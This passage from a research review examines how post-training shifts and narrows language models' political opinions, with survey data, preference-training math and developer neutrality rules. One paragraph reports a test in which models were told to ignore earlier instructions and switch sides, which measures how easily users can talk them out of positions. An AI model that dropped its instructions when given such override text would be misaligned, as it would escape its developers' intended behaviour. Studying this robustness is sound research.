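If answers are scored +1 or −1 and m is a respondent's average, the variance is 1 − m². It ranges from 0 for a respondent who always takes the same side to 1 for one who splits evenly. The median voter's variance was 0.79, so m was about 0.46 in one direction or the other, which means 73% of answers were on one side and 27% on the other. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, which corresponds to a split of about 81 to 19.

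The next table gives the results for the models in the 2022 survey. The counts are calculated from the percentages and variances in the paper, and the totals vary because some models gave no valid answer to a few questions.

| Model | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, tuned | Variance, base | Variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 17 of 41 | 9 of 42 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 46 | 8 of 46 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
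| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 of 45 | 9 of 46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The base version of Llama was about as one-sided as the median voter, and the other two base models split their answers almost evenly between the two sides. All the tuned versions were about as one-sided as strong partisans. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that post-training moves a model to the left and makes its positions more coherent.

The fall in variance is mostly the leftward shift measured in another way. The variance depends only on the share of conservative answers, so it must fall when a model that starts near an even split swaps conservative answers for liberal ones.

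The variance also doesn't show which answers go together. Someone who is conservative on every economic question and liberal on every social one may score close to 1, and so will someone who answers by tossing a coin. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the base Falcon's about 35% of the time, but one at least as uneven as the base Llama's only about 0.2% of the time. Of the three base models, only Llama shows a clear leaning in these counts.

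Even tuned models are one-sided only on some kinds of question. The researchers also had their main set of 43 models vote on bills in Congress and on Supreme Court cases, and coded each vote by whether it matched most Republicans or most Democrats. The models' variance averaged 0.60 on the voter survey, but the median was 0.66 on the bills and 0.99 on the court cases. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. A tuned model may therefore lean consistently only when it can tell from the wording where each party stands.

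### Earlier comparisons

Researchers had already noticed the gap between base and tuned models, though with older models and less reliable answers. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 tuned models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most tests placed the tuned models left of center. The base models scored near the center, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by random answers.

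About 42% of the base models' replies contained no valid answer, compared with 11% for the tuned models. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to one of the test's answer options. GPT-3.5's choices agreed with Rozado's own reading for only 56% of a sample of base-model replies. Rozado therefore calls the base-model results inconclusive.

Base models look less neutral when the question is about famous politicians. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) had each model vote 100 times between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, with each name first in half of the prompts. The tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral and Qwen1.5 72B chose Biden every time, while their base versions chose him 85, 47 and 100 times, respectively. The base Llama voted for Trump only when his name came first, and even then it chose Biden in 35 of 50 votes.

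Potter and colleagues then asked open questions about the two candidates' policies on 45 topics and scored the replies with a dictionary of positive and negative words. The table shows how much more positive the replies about Biden were.

| Question | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| What the policies are | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| Their positive effects | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| Their negative effects | 0.012 | 0.117 |

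A sentiment dictionary can't separate tone from subject. A neutral description of a crime policy will contain more negative words than a neutral description of an education policy, whoever proposed it. The comparison between base and tuned models is more reliable because both answered the same questions. It suggests that the base models already favored Biden and that post-training increased the difference.

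Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, dealt with the problem of models that agree with everything. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, an academic survey of social attitudes, and wrote a reworded version and a politically reversed version of each. With ten ways of introducing the statement, this made 30 prompts per statement. Their score was

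(net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2,

where net agreement is the share of replies that agree minus the share that disagree. A model that agrees with every statement has the same net agreement on both sides and scores 0.

The tuned models generally scored further left than the base models, so a tendency to agree can't be the whole reason for the leftward shift. But the scores often changed a lot with the prompt. Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of the replies because their classifier labeled them with low confidence. This could affect the base models' results most if their replies were the hardest to classify.

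The pattern may extend beyond left and right to geopolitics. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of seven models from the United States, France and China, in the three countries' languages. It traces the models' geopolitical bias to post-training and finds that the language of the prompt can amplify it. However, the test used forced multiple-choice questions, which base models often answer without regard to the content.

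Haller and colleagues found a less uniform effect with their Swiss questions. Post-training shifted the models' leanings slightly or moderately on most questions, but reversed them on a few, including one about stay-at-home parenting. When the researchers left the politician's other answers out of the prompt, the base versions of Llama and OLMo stopped giving yes-or-no answers. Part of the gap between base and tuned models in other studies may therefore come from asking base models questions in a form they handle badly.

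### Whether the leaning was there before tuning

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared open training data with models. They reported an average correlation of 0.87 between the two, and found the match in most base models before any post-training. Their results seem to contradict Aldahoul and colleagues, because if base models already have the leaning of their data, that leaning can't begin in post-training.

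The results conflict largely because the studies measure different things. A correlation ignores how strong a leaning is, so a base model that leans only slightly can correlate strongly with its data and still score near the center on the party scale. Ceron and colleagues also averaged over thousands of answers to each statement, which can reveal a leaning too weak to show up in 46 answers.

A stronger version of this idea is that the base model has the same leaning as the tuned one, but hides it by answering many questions at random. The counts from Aldahoul and colleagues allow a rough test. Suppose a base model answers a share a of the questions as its tuned version would and tosses a coin for the rest. Then

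liberal share of base answers = a × (liberal share of tuned answers) + (1 − a) × 0.5.

Solving for a gives 73% for Llama, 30% for Falcon and 11% for Qwen. The base Qwen would then be answering 89% of the questions at random. Random answers would match across the two orders half the time, so Qwen's answers should have agreed in about 55% of cases, but they agreed in more than 85%.

Random answering therefore can't explain why Qwen and Falcon scored near the center. Their answers were mostly repeatable but did not add up to a partisan position. A habit that has little to do with the policy, such as preferring the word "Support", would also produce repeatable answers, so the test does not rule out that such a habit hid a political leaning.

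The questionnaires differed too, and the choice of questions clearly affects how partisan a base model looks. Llama's base version was between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions but within about a point of unaffiliated voters on the 2024 ones. The questions are less likely to explain why every tuned version moved left in both years, since each base and tuned pair answered the same ones.

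No model appears in both studies, so differences in their results could reflect real differences between the models. Giving the voter survey to the base and tuned versions of Olmo 3 would make the results much easier to compare.

Post-training could also strengthen a leaning without changing its direction. It makes a model's answers to the same question less varied, so a 60% preference for the liberal answer might become a 95% preference. This explanation fits Llama, which had a clear leaning before tuning and moved only slightly further, but it fits Qwen poorly because Qwen had almost no leaning to strengthen.

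Rozado raises the related possibility that pretraining teaches a model left-leaning views that appear only once it learns to answer questions, even if it learns from politically neutral examples. An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some evidence against this. They fine-tuned base models to answer poll questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly disagree, taking half of the example answers from each group. In most cases, the resulting models did not strongly favor either group. A strong hidden leaning should have appeared once the models could answer properly, but the balanced examples might have canceled a weak one.

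The comparisons suggest that post-training accounts for most of the political leaning in tuned models. Some base models, especially larger ones, already lean slightly in the same direction. Post-training seems to strengthen an existing leaning in Llama 3.1 70B, while the survey results for Qwen 2.5 7B are closer to post-training introducing one.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training has several stages, and comparing only the base and finished models doesn't show which stages matter. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models repeatedly during post-training. They started from four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o judged how likely each reply was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

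Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. The researchers used two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and a chatbot) and Alpaca (tasks and answers that a language model wrote). Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

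Training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 0.38, and that probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the probability of a neutral reply but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Both datasets are meant to teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so a developer could change a model's political replies this way without intending to.

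A model that stays neutral in conversation may still choose the liberal answer when it has to pick "Support" or "Oppose", as in the voter survey. This could explain why WildChat's effect seems to conflict with the leftward shift in that survey.

Fine-tuning can push models to the right as well as to the left. Rozado trained one version of GPT-3.5 on 7.6 million tokens of left-leaning text and another on 6.8 million tokens of right-leaning text, including magazine articles, book excerpts and synthetic answers. Each version moved in the intended direction on the political tests. The right-leaning version's result shows that a few million tokens can overcome an already tuned model's leaning.

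Liu and colleagues measured how closely a model follows the balance of opinion in its fine-tuning data. They took questions from OpinionQA on which the majority answers of two groups differ, including 200 on which Democrats and Republicans differ. From these they built 11 sets of training examples, in which one group supplied anything from 0% to 100% of the answers. They then trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on each set and calculated

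agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2).

If 70% of the training examples came from group 1, a model that matched its data exactly would score 0.7. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models leaned further towards the majority group than their data did, an effect Liu and colleagues call amplification. The effect persisted when they used the full answer probabilities instead of only the top answer, and when they mixed in general training data. Having the models reason before answering reduced it.

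The models also moved towards the majority group on questions the training had not covered, but less far. A modest imbalance in the example answers could therefore produce a stronger leaning on the issues those answers cover and a milder one on others. That would help explain how tuned models come to resemble strong Democrats without any developer choosing partisan examples.

Liu and colleagues tried to measure the models' positions before fine-tuning, but the base models chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. The researchers discarded these answers because the models had not yet learned to reply with an option number, so the choices were not evidence about values. As a result, the experiment can show what fine-tuning teaches a model but not what opinions that training replaced.

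### Preference training

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, usually didn't change the positions models had learned in fine-tuning. This is probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style, length or tone and rarely take opposite sides.

They describe the changes as minimal, but some were not. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, raised the probability of a supportive reply about climate change by 0.20, and another method, SimPO, raised it by 0.27. Both increases are larger than the 0.15 rise that fine-tuning on Alpaca produced for immigration. Preference training can evidently change a model's replies on particular topics even when the data contain no obvious political contrast.

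To test DPO on clearly contrasting answers, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as better, DPO raised the small Llama's support for immigration by 0.53. Marking the opposing answers as better moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main position. DPO compares the model with a copy of itself from before this stage, and the researchers argue that this keeps it close to the views it learned in fine-tuning.

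PPO barely changed the same model's support for immigration, whichever side the researchers preferred. PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model departs from its fine-tuned version, and reducing that penalty allowed larger changes. The same political data can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on the algorithm and its settings.

Liu and colleagues found something similar when they tried to remove a political leaning. They fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set, with 40% to 60% Democratic answers, brought every copy to equal agreement with Democrats and Republicans. DPO on a balanced set changed their agreement little. It made a strongly Democratic model neutral only when a clear majority of the answers in the set were Republican.

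The order of training also affected how firmly a model held its position. The researchers told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's majority answer. Among models with two stages of training, those that favored Democrats after both stages switched on 14% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer. Those that were neutral after the first stage and favored Democrats after the second switched on 39%. Models with similar survey answers can therefore differ in how easily a user can talk them out of those answers.

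Supervised fine-tuning therefore had the larger role in both studies, at least with common datasets. Neither study followed a commercial model through all of its post-training, and companies may use preference data with a much stronger political contrast.

### Opinions passed from one model to another

Many fine-tuning examples come from other language models, and Rozado suggested that ChatGPT's political leaning might have spread to its competitors this way. But he doubted that this could explain every model's leaning, since they would all have had to use enough of ChatGPT's output.

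Liu and colleagues tested whether opinions can spread through examples that contain no opinions. They trained pairs of Llama models to favor opposite groups, then had each model answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, including one of arithmetic word problems. They fine-tuned smaller base models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on these answers.

In every combination tested, the smaller models differed in the same direction as their teacher models. A developer who removed every political example from a fine-tuning set could still pass on another chatbot's political leaning by training on that chatbot's answers to arithmetic problems.

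## How preference training narrows and mutes the views a model expresses

Post-training changes both which way a model's answers lean and how varied they are. In theory, preference training can turn a view that 60% of raters prefer into one that the model expresses 98% of the time. However, tests from 2026 suggest that supervised fine-tuning often narrows the answers more than preference training does. Developers also train assistants not to take sides, so some of the lost variety is intentional.

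### How a small majority becomes near certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what preference training would do to a question with two possible answers if the training worked perfectly. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, which learns to score answers so that the scores predict raters' choices. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the first answer. The standard method assumes that this share depends only on the gap between the two scores, r₁ and r₂:

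p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If a fraction p of raters prefers the first of two answers, a reward model that fits the raters exactly must therefore score that answer ln(p / (1 − p)) higher than the second. If 60% prefer the first answer, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Developers then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point, which is usually the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. The training maximizes

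average score − β × KL(trained model, starting model),

where KL measures how much the two models' answer distributions differ and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the rescaling and leaves the odds:

trained odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

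DPO has no separate reward model, but its best solution is the same.

If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers before training, and 60% of raters prefer the first, the odds of it giving the first answer after training are 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, the odds are 1.5, so the model gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58, so the model gives the first answer 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

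| Raters who prefer the first answer | How often the model gives it, β = 1 | How often the model gives it, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

A modest majority of raters can outweigh the model's starting lean. If the model began by giving the first answer only 10% of the time, a 60% majority of raters favoring that answer would raise that share to about 86% at β = 0.1.

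The derivation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' exact split and that training continues until it reaches the best solution. In practice, a reward model may be trained on only one or two ratings of any pair of answers and has to generalize from other pairs, and developers often stop training early.

The raters must also have compared answers that take opposite sides. Bhatia and colleagues found that such comparisons are rare in two popular preference datasets. If raters don't favor either side, the formula predicts no change in the model's position.

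Some of the raters who chose the second answer may have made a mistake. In HH-RLHF, one of those datasets, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues cite work that attributes much of this to random noise. The formula treats such errors the same as disagreements over values, so following the majority corrects mistakes but also removes minority views.

Slocum and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which is to weight separately the penalty's effects of keeping the model near its starting point and keeping its answers varied. When they trained a small Mistral model on HH-RLHF, a higher weight on variety made its replies differ more in content and wording, with less loss of quality than raising the temperature. In a separate test with factual multiple-choice questions, DPO made a model more overconfident, and the new method corrected this. These results support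 the mechanism, though the main experiments covered general chat, mathematics and factual questions, not political ones.

### Whose opinions reward models favor

Training amplifies the opinions that the reward model scores highly, so it matters who holds them. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score the answers to 493 OpinionQA questions, converted the scores into answer distributions and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The reward models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The rankings were fairly similar across the seven models, and prompts that named a particular group had very little effect.

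These groups differ from the liberal, educated groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best in the original OpinionQA study. However, this ranking is weak evidence that reward models favor the views of poorer Americans. Near-uniform answers would also make a model look close to people on low incomes, as they did for the base models in that study.

Converting scores to percentages also hides how strongly a reward model would affect training. If one answer scores 0.41 more than the other, Elle's method gives 60% and 40%, which looks fairly representative. Training with β = 0.1 would turn the same gap into 98% and 2%. A reward model can therefore look balanced in this test and still produce a language model that almost always gives one answer.

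### What the 2024 comparisons found

The earlier comparisons of base and tuned models fit the theory but could not isolate preference training. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave questions from international opinion surveys to LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3 models and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's answers and those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. For Americans, the distance rose after post-training from 0.37 to 0.53 in Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 in Gemma 7B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 in GPT-3. The tuned models' answers also had lower entropy, meaning that more of the probability was on a few options.

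This measure, like the OpinionQA score, penalizes certainty, so a greater distance doesn't mean that the tuned models' opinions were less popular. If people split 40/30/20/10 over four options, a model that always gives the most popular answer is 0.52 away from them, while one that gives each answer equally often is only 0.17 away.

Results for Alpaca and Tulu, two early tuned versions of LLaMA, suggest that this effect doesn't require preference training. The paper groups them with RLHF models, but their developers used only supervised fine-tuning. The distance from Americans' answers was 0.38 for the original LLaMA, 0.41 for Alpaca and 0.52 for Tulu, the same as for the tuned Gemma.

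In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked two versions of Llama 2 7B, base and tuned, 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial subjects, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. They sampled five replies to each question from each version, and GPT-4 sorted the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's replies were "yes" or "no". The tuned model gave "both" far more often, and its five replies to a question were more likely to take the same position. Its replies averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model.

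A longer reply can contain several of the views that a base model would express only one at a time. Lake and colleagues tested whether post-training removes useful information, using 50 open-ended questions that were mostly requests for information or advice. When a base model's reply contained material missing from the tuned model's reply, GPT-4 usually rated the base reply as unhelpful. The researchers conclude that little useful information is lost. That is plausible for advice on time management, but less certain for political views, which the test barely covered. GPT-4 is also a tuned model, so it may prefer the style of other tuned models.

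When the prompt contained three examples of an assistant's answers, the base model's replies became more consistent and more like the tuned model's. On the mixture account, the examples pointed to an author who writes balanced answers, and the base model could already imitate that author.

The theory can also explain why preference training might favor balanced replies. Suppose 20% of raters like a balanced reply best, 40% a liberal one and 40% a conservative one, and that all the partisans prefer the balanced reply to the other side's. The balanced reply then wins 60% of comparisons against either partisan reply, because the 20% and the opposing partisans vote for it. If the model is equally likely to give each reply at first, training with β = 0.1 would make it give the balanced one about 97% of the time, even though only 20% of raters like that reply best.

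### Which stage narrows the answers

Those 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they used older models and compared only the beginning and end of post-training. Newer work tests the stages in between. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The models answered "oak" 95% of the time, whereas in an older study of people's first responses, only 31% named oak. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

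None of these answers is better than the others, so removing bad answers can't explain a loss of variety here. Parikh also ran three open models at every stage of post-training. The table shows the average entropy, in bits, of their answers.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
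| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

An entropy of 3.19 bits is equivalent to about nine equally likely answers, and 1.35 bits to between two and three. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the drop in entropy in every model. Later stages lowered it a little more in the two OLMo models and hardly changed it in Tülu.

Part of the fall comes from the model learning to answer the question, since a base model may continue the prompt without naming a tree. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities of about six common answers in each category. In the largest model, supervised fine-tuning raised the most common answer's share of their combined probability from 44% to 58%. When the model wrote freely, that answer's share of replies rose from 23% to 54%. So the model became more conventional, but by less than its written answers suggest.

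The base models already favored the conventional answers, ranking the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise this figure, but mostly made the models give their existing top answer more often. An opinion could become fixed in the same way if a base model already leaned slightly towards it, but the census tested only word choices.

The post-training stage that most reduces the variety of a model's outputs depends on the training data and methods. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, that both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Across 15 tasks, Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct lost most during DPO. A third version, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base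 model, kept 93% of the base model's variety.

Slocum and colleagues' formula doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which has no raters and no β. Supervised fine-tuning will still make a model's answers less varied if the training examples are less varied than the pretraining text, which is likely when other language models wrote them.

### Refusing, listing and repeating

People may say a chatbot's political views have been suppressed when it refuses to take a side, lists several views in one answer, or repeats the same view every time. The next table shows what each behavior would look like if someone asked the chatbot ten times whether to raise taxes on the wealthy.

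| Behavior | Ten replies | Views in one reply | Entropy of the positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a 60/40 split | Six in favor, four against | One | 0.97 bits |
| Refusing to take a side | Ten statements that it has no opinion | None | 0 |
| Listing several views | Ten summaries of both sides | Two | 0 |
| Repeating one view | Ten arguments in favor | One | 0 |

Entropy doesn't distinguish the last three rows, but they affect readers very differently. A reader gets one side of the argument from a single base model reply and both sides from a list, while only repetition pushes every reader in the same direction.

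A test's format determines which behaviors it can detect. A test with lettered answers and no neutral option can detect only repetition, not refusals or lists, as when text-davinci-003 put 99% of its probability on one option. In free-text answers, Röttger and colleagues mostly found refusals, and Lake and colleagues found lists. The rise in neutral answers that Osman and colleagues measured could reflect either behavior, as could the compression that Tam found inside Llama 3.1.

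### What developers ask for

Some of this behavior follows written rules. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should by default answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On disputed topics, it should give the strongest arguments for each position and cover each in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. It should still state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and not pretend that an easy question is complicated.

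OpenAI describes two acceptable replies for when a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action. In one, the assistant says it has no opinion and offers to present different perspectives. In the other, it summarizes what supporters and critics argue. If the user insists that it pick a side, the assistant in the sample reply flips an imaginary coin. A model that chose its answers by coin flip would score near the center of a political survey, unlike the tuned models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested.

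Users can override the default. If someone asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three stories, the assistant should write it without insisting on balance. OpenAI says an assistant could steer people by emphasizing points selectively, omitting viewpoints or refusing to engage with controversial topics, so a model that avoided politics altogether would break the rules. The company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), it says it wants ChatGPT to have no political bias "in any direction".

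*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) sets the goal of giving opposing political viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". An assistant could meet this standard by writing equally good essays for opposite sides when users ask for them, so it does not have to present both sides in every reply.

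Suppose a rule like these leads 95% of raters to prefer balanced replies. If balanced and partisan replies start out equally likely, the two-answer formula predicts that the trained model would give a balanced reply 95% of the time, even at β = 1. A gentler training method would bring back few partisan replies, because the raters themselves would have rejected them.

### The arguments for and against reticence

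OpenAI defends its default by arguing that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, and that an assistant should help humanity without shaping it. The number of users strengthens this argument. A columnist who favors a tax competes with other columnists, but an assistant that argued for the tax in every conversation could influence hundreds of millions of people at once.

Copying the public's mixture of views would avoid that uniform influence but create other problems. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, from Overton pluralism, in which a reply covers all the reasonable answers. If the public were split 60/40 in favor of a tax, a distributionally pluralistic assistant would give 60% of users only the case for it and 40% only the case against it. It would also express harmful opinions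 as often as people hold them, and its developers would have to decide which population to copy. A good summary of both sides is more useful to most users, but a researcher who wants to simulate survey respondents needs the distribution, which a tuned assistant that gives everyone the same balanced reply doesn't reproduce.

One objection to reticence is that it can hide a political lean. Users may trust an assistant more when it says it has no opinion, even though it might choose the liberal answer in a survey or describe one party's policies more warmly. The comparisons of base and tuned models give this objection some support, since tuned models refused or gave neutral answers in some tests and leaned left in others. But a lean that appears only when a researcher forces a choice may have little effect on ordinary conversations. To find out, researchers would have to check whether replies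 that seem balanced give one side better arguments, more space or kinder wording.

A rule of neutrality also requires someone to decide which questions are open. OpenAI treats euthanasia as contested and slavery as settled. Few people would dispute either choice, but many other questions are harder to classify. The company concedes that its assistant may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong.

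Another objection is that training removes minority views. In the two-answer formula with β = 0.1, a view that 20% of raters prefer would appear in about one reply in a million. Listing several views can prevent this, but only for views the developer considers reasonable and popular enough to include. Sorensen and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of presenting a poorly supported view as equal to a well-supported one.

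Asking a second assistant may not help much. In the One-Word Census, when a model avoided the most common answer, it usually gave the same second choice as other models. Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. If the same is true of political arguments, a view missing from one assistant's summary will probably be missing from the others, and users will have to know about it already to ask for it.

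## How people acquire opinions and how stable those are

When people answer the same yes-or-no question twice, about one in four gives a different answer the second time, even if only a few minutes have passed. Political scientists have disagreed about the reason since the 1960s, and one of their explanations resembles the account of a base model as a mixture of authors. But each person answers from the experience of a single life, usually one with parents, a party and personal interests at stake, so people's opinions are steadier than random draws from the views of the public.

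### Answers that change between interviews

Philip Converse started the argument in 1964 with a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by flipping a coin.

A third interview helped explain why people's answers had changed. Their first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers should have been better predictors, because less time had passed. (With three samples from a base model, the first would also predict the third as well as the second does, since each run starts from the same weights.) Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions on any given issue and that most of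 the others answered as if at random. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which asked whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Fewer than 20% of the electorate had firm views on it. The model fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

Converse also found that ordinary voters' views on one policy poorly predicted their views on another, unless both policies concerned the same visible group. Answers to two questions about the treatment of Black Americans correlated at 0.57, well above any of the 28 pairs in Converse's main comparison. Party loyalty was far more stable than any opinion on policy.

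Later surveys found similar instability. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports on a panel that answered questions about relations with Russia and about government services in January 1980 and again in June. When answers were grouped into one side, the other side, a middle position and "unsure", only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

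In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) argued that people's survey answers are inconsistent over time mainly because the questions are vague. Someone with a fixed, mildly liberal view might choose 3 on a seven-point scale one year and 4 the next, and the survey would record a change of opinion where there was none. Achen estimated how much error this vagueness introduces and concluded that it accounts for nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) supported this view by averaging each person's answers to many questions on one broad subject, so that random errors partly canceled out. The averages were much more stable than the single answers.

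But Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) point out in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* that averaging makes answers steadier whatever causes the randomness. They looked instead for people whose answers should be unstable only if the opinions themselves are. They measured whether a person knew which presidential candidate was further left on an issue, which Converse had called knowing "what goes with what". The table uses the answers that 475 Americans gave to four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976.

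| Issues on which the person placed the candidates correctly | Correlation between the person's 1972 and 1976 views |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| One | 0.55 |
| Two | 0.54 |
| Three | 0.79 |
| All four | 0.88 |

Everyone answered the same questions, so vague wording alone can't explain the differences. The wording may have been vaguer to people who followed politics less, but general political knowledge made little difference, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.67. Freeder and colleagues found similar results in other American and British panels. They estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, mostly people who know the parties' positions and agree with their own party. They leave open whether knowing the positions makes opinions stable or having stable opinions leads people to learn the positions.

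The experiments in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) cast doubt on both Converse's explanation and Achen's. In most of them, participants chose between two hypothetical candidates, then faced the same choice again after several similar ones. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% switched their answer. Their opinions had no time to change, and in an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 participants mentioned seeing a repeated question. Jenke and King also rewrote four standard questions to remove faults such as missing labels. Instability rose slightly for two and fell slightly for the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

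Some researchers attribute much of the switching to randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, they told participants that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote for four offices. A voter who wanted the best chance of being right would pick A every time, but 45% of participants did not. Across eight such experiments, an average of about half did not. Some may have split their votes on purpose, as an investor spreads risk, but the behavior resembles probability matching, in which people choose each option about as often as it is likely to be right. A base model sampled at temperature 1 behaves similarly.

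Other results from the same experiments are compatible with Achen's explanation. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question asking them to place themselves on a 1-to-7 scale on environmental regulation. Having seven options instead of two makes a changed answer more likely, but the difficult wording probably contributed too. People who spent only two seconds on a choice switched about half the time, as they would if they were flipping a coin, and the rate leveled off at 22% among those who took ten seconds or more.

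Jenke and King give a formula for how often a person switches between two answers:

chance of switching = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the person gives the first answer on any one occasion. The average of 23% would result if everyone gave their preferred answer 87% of the time. It would also result if 54% of people never changed their answer and the other 46% flipped coins, which is Converse's picture. Two answers from each person can't separate a public that wavers a little from one that is divided between the certain and the indifferent. The same formula applies to a base model, and there a researcher can do what no survey can, which is to ask a thousand times and measure p directly.

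### Considerations and authors

In Zaller and Feldman's theory, most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues, meaning reasons to favor one side or the other, rather than an opinion ready for each survey question. A question brings some of these considerations to mind, partly by chance, and recently used ones are more likely to come up. The person then answers by averaging whatever has come to mind.

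One of their examples is a teacher interviewed twice in 1987. In May, the teacher emphatically favored more government spending because the country had an educational crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, without mentioning schools. A base model could produce the same pair of replies by sampling a different author each time. Each reply is one-sided and makes sense by itself, so reading one would not reveal the other.

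Suppose someone has ten equally strong considerations about an inheritance tax, six in favor and four against, and each is equally likely to come to mind. If only one does, the person supports the tax 60% of the time, the same rate as a base model whose likely authors divide 60/40 in favor. If more come to mind, the person goes with the majority of them.

| Considerations that come to mind | Chance of supporting the tax | Chance of the same answer twice |
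|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 67% | 56% |
| 5 | 74% | 61% |
| 7 | 83% | 72% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

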